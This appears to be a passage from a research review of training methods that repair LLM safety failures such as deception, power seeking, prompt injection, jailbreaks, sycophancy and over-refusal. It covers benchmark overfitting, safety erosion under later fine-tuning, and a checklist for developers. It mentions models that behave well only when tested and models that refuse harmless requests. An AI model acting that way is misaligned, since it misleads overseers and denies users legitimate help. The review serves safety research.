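| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2.7× |
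| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 2× |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers chose one leading method per failure and used it to train a larger model, which improved as well. The chosen methods also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

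Every accepted method passed a capability check on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. A model failed only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's, so a model could lose several points and still pass.

These fixes were targeted, but few trained the model only on its failures. Of all the methods the agents proposed, 63% included ordinary data or a KL penalty to preserve the model's abilities, and 55% used matched examples that differed in only one respect. The winning method for deception, for instance, used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

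A human researcher's proposal for the same failure was closer to failure-only training. It concentrated on prompts where the model gave in to pressure to say something false, and used the model's own honest answers as targets. But it also included ordinary questions and prompts that pushed the model towards the truth. The two methods differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't show whether selecting failures helped.

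### What happens with only one benchmark

The fixes generalised much less reliably when the agents optimised a single benchmark. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team only on Open Prompt Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on a second prompt injection test, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9%).

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on a fourth test, InjecAgent, which the main experiment used as its held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A method with serious weaknesses could therefore have passed that benchmark, so one unseen test is not enough to show that a fix generalises.

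The researchers repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. Each team's winning method produced an average change close to zero on three benchmarks the team had not seen.

Excessive refusal also improved scores on one benchmark, HarmBench. Methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap on it, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted.

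Even with several benchmarks, higher scores did not always mean better behaviour. Petri rated the original deception model 7.5 out of 10 for dishonesty. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4 and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7, but the difference between the two methods is not meaningful. The lowest-ranked method slightly improved every benchmark score but raised the dishonesty rating to 8.1. Developers should use a separate audit to decide when to stop optimising.

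### Fixing one failure can worsen another

When training fixes one failure, its effect on other failures remains uncertain. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. It can reduce sycophancy, but Chen and colleagues warn that it can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has.

To study such side effects, they had agents work on ten failures at once in two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They rejected any version that became significantly worse on one of the ten. Small declines were common. Helping with harmful tasks, one of the ten failures, got worse in 135 of 340 versions of GLM and 51 of 227 versions of Qwen. But only two versions in total got worse on any failure by a statistically significant amount.

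The more serious trade-off was with helpfulness. Of the 73 rejected versions of the smaller model, 69 refused too many harmless requests. The best rejected version scored 48.0 on a combined measure of progress, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. A developer who checked only the ten failures would have chosen a model that refused far more often.

Chen and colleagues also tried the joint approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tested more than 50 training sets over about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which contained about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

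Anthropic describes this training set as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison overstates the small set's advantage, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the audit covered only ten failures. Sonnet 5 also used the audit to choose its best attempt, which tends to inflate the score. Still, the result suggests that a strong model may need few examples to correct failures that developers can already measure.

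### Why the two results can both be right

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on data similar to a test generalised poorly, while Chen and colleagues found that targeted fixes carried over to new tests. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how each study defined generalisation. Chen and colleagues' held-out tests measured the same failure in another form, such as sycophancy on different questions. Anthropic's broader audit also looked for other kinds of misbehaviour. A fix for sycophancy could pass every new sycophancy test without making blackmail less likely.

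The training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues used scenarios with a single structure, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their fixes became unreliable too. The agents also tried dozens or hundreds of methods, so their best result is not comparable with a first attempt at imitation.

The content of the responses mattered in both studies. Kutasov and colleagues used test-like scenarios and cut misalignment from 22% to about 1% by improving the responses and adding more data. The remaining weakness was outside the honeypots.

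For failure-only training, this suggests collecting several forms of a failure before training on it. If a model gives dangerous instructions only when a request is written in one code, examples in that code may be enough. If it deceives users in chat, in tool calls and in reports on its own work, the failure set should cover all three. The developer probably needs broader data that address the cause if new forms keep appearing after training.

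### How later fine-tuning erodes safety

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own tasks, and doing so can weaken the model's safety training even when the data is harmless. *GR-SAP* measured this effect in Llama 3 during fine-tuning on GSM8K. The share of WildJailbreak prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from 10.5% to 21.5% after 3,000 steps and 22.9% after 7,000.

The main remedy is to include some safety data in the later training. The paper's method has the model write risky prompts and answer them, replaces unsafe answers with safe ones, and makes these examples 10% of the new training set. The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning, averaged over five harmless tasks and four safety tests. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

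| Model | No safety data | Model's own safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 0.50% | 2.53% | 14.01% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 0.58% | 3.62% | 31.60% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% | 11.78% | 42.21% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% | 12.81% | 43.42% |

The model's own data reduced harmful answers in all four cases, usually with little loss of accuracy on the new task. BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe, so developers should check public safety data before using it.

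Mixing a few hundred safety examples into later fine-tuning can be enough to make most attacks fail. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions. Without safety data, about 58% of attacks on the resulting model succeeded. Adding 150 random safety examples lowered this to 27%, and adding 500 lowered it to 9%. With 150 refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across types of harm, the rate was 20%. The model also refused more harmless questions as the number of safety examples grew.

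Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models for five passes through several harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, Qwen3-4B was safer, and the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average. A test at a single point in training could therefore exaggerate the damage or miss it.

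Some of the measured damage may also come from judges misgrading incoherent answers. For example, one model answered safety prompts with single letters after training on multiple-choice questions.

### Making the original training more durable

Adding safety data to later fine-tuning works only if whoever does that fine-tuning cooperates. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead try to make the original safety training harder to undo. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a certain KL divergence of the current one.

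In the worst case, even a small change to the model during later training could raise its failure rate sharply. If later training shifts the model's answers to a risky prompt by a KL divergence of 0.14, a failure rate of 1% could rise to about 10%, and a rate of 0.1% could rise to about 5%. Training on harmless data isn't designed to cause the worst case, but a low failure rate right after safety fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the fix will last.

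FRPO replaces the average reward for a prompt with

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to low-reward answers. If safe answers earn 1, harmful ones earn 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the update for a prompt that fails 1% of the time is about three times as large as under ordinary reward training. For a prompt that fails 90% of the time, it is about half as large. FRPO thus focuses on rare failures while still training on every answer. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that it substantially reduced the loss of safety during later fine-tuning on several models.

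OpenAI's training on beneficial traits may also make good behaviour more durable. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trained model to give bad medical advice, its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. The other model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the difference may have little to do with the beneficial traits.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. But that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test than training on mathematics or programming.

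### Whether failure-only fixes last

It is unclear how well failure-only fixes survive later fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues report results for models immediately after safety training. Chen and colleagues say they did not test whether their fixes persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A method that penalises only failures may make them just rare enough to go unnoticed, and a small shift could then bring them back.

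The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *GR-SAP* that compared ways to handle prompts the model answers unsafely. For Llama 3, 4.99% of answers were harmful after fine-tuning when these prompts were left out of the safety data, compared with 0.58% when they were kept with corrected answers. For OLMo 2, which was already very safe, the figures were 0.55% and 0.50%. This is a good reason to save corrected failures and include them in later training, at least for models with many failures left to correct. The experiment does not show that a fix would last without this data, and the paper did not measure over-refusal.

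### Checks before accepting a fix

A developer can reject many bad fixes cheaply by leaving the slowest tests until last:

1. Before training, set a limit for each result and reserve test prompts. Keep at least one test out of all decisions about the method.
2. Check that the trained model writes sensible answers. Chen and colleagues automatically flagged answers with fewer than three words or a lot of repetition.
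3. Sample new answers from the original and trained models on held-out prompts of the kind that failed. Have people label some of them, including answers that the judge considers safe.
4. Test other forms of the same failure, using several benchmarks from different sources. If the fix works on only some of them, add the missing forms to the training data.
5. Measure refusals of harmless requests, especially those that resemble the failures.
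6. Run a broad audit for other kinds of misbehaviour, and reject the fix if any gets significantly worse. Check too whether the model has become more likely to notice that it is being tested, since it may behave well only during tests.
7. Run the paired capability test, and apply the limit to the whole confidence interval for the loss.
8. Fine-tune copies of both the original and the repaired model on the same harmless tasks, then repeat the safety and refusal tests after each pass through the data. If the original model's failure rate goes from 10% to 15% and the repaired model's from 2% to 12%, the benefit of the fix has shrunk from eight points to three.
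9. Run the reserved test once. If the model fails, add the new failures to the training data and reserve a different test for the next attempt.
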